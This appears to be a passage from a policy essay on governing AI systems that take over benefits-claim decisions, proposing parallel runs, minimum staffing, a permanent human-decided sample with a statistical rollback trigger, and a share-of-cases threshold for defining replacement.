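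Of the four, only the permanent sample continues after the cutover. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) supports it with a mathematical model in which a modest amount of compulsory practice preserves a disproportionate share of human ability. In the same model, perfectly reliable AI leaves people most vulnerable in the long run because they never have to practise. These results are theoretical, and the right amount of practice for a benefits clerk is unknown.

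A sample should also be acceptable to people who object to delay. If clerks decide 2 percent of 100,000 claims a year and get 4 percent of those wrong, compared with 2 percent for the system, the sample adds about 40 wrong decisions a year, and adjudication would catch most of them. The six-month delay for everyone added 1,000 wrong decisions.

The sample could trigger an automatic return to the clerks, as on the railways, but with people doing the checking. The agency would adjudicate about 167 sampled claims a month, and if the system got ten or more wrong in a month, that type of claim would go back to the clerks. If the system's error rate were still 2 percent, it would reach ten errors by chance about once in forty years. If the rate had risen to 8 percent, it would have an 87 percent chance of reaching ten in the first month. As in a parallel run, the count could miss errors that the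 clerks also make.

If a system takes over a department's work, it seems reasonable to require a parallel run of at least one full cycle, an independent decision based on the evidence, a minimum staff and a permanent sample. These requirements would be excessive for a system that an organisation can replace within a day, and a short run would probably be enough.

The law would also have to define when a system replaces people. *The Architecture of AI Transformation* (2025) describes how organisations often drift into replacement. A chatbot first drafts replies for staff, then handles whole categories of enquiry, and may finally eliminate a tier of the service. Each step looks like a small efficiency gain, so there is no cutover, and a rule tied to one would never apply. A regulator could instead measure the share of cases that no person decides, and require the comparison when that share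 passes a set level, such as 10 percent.
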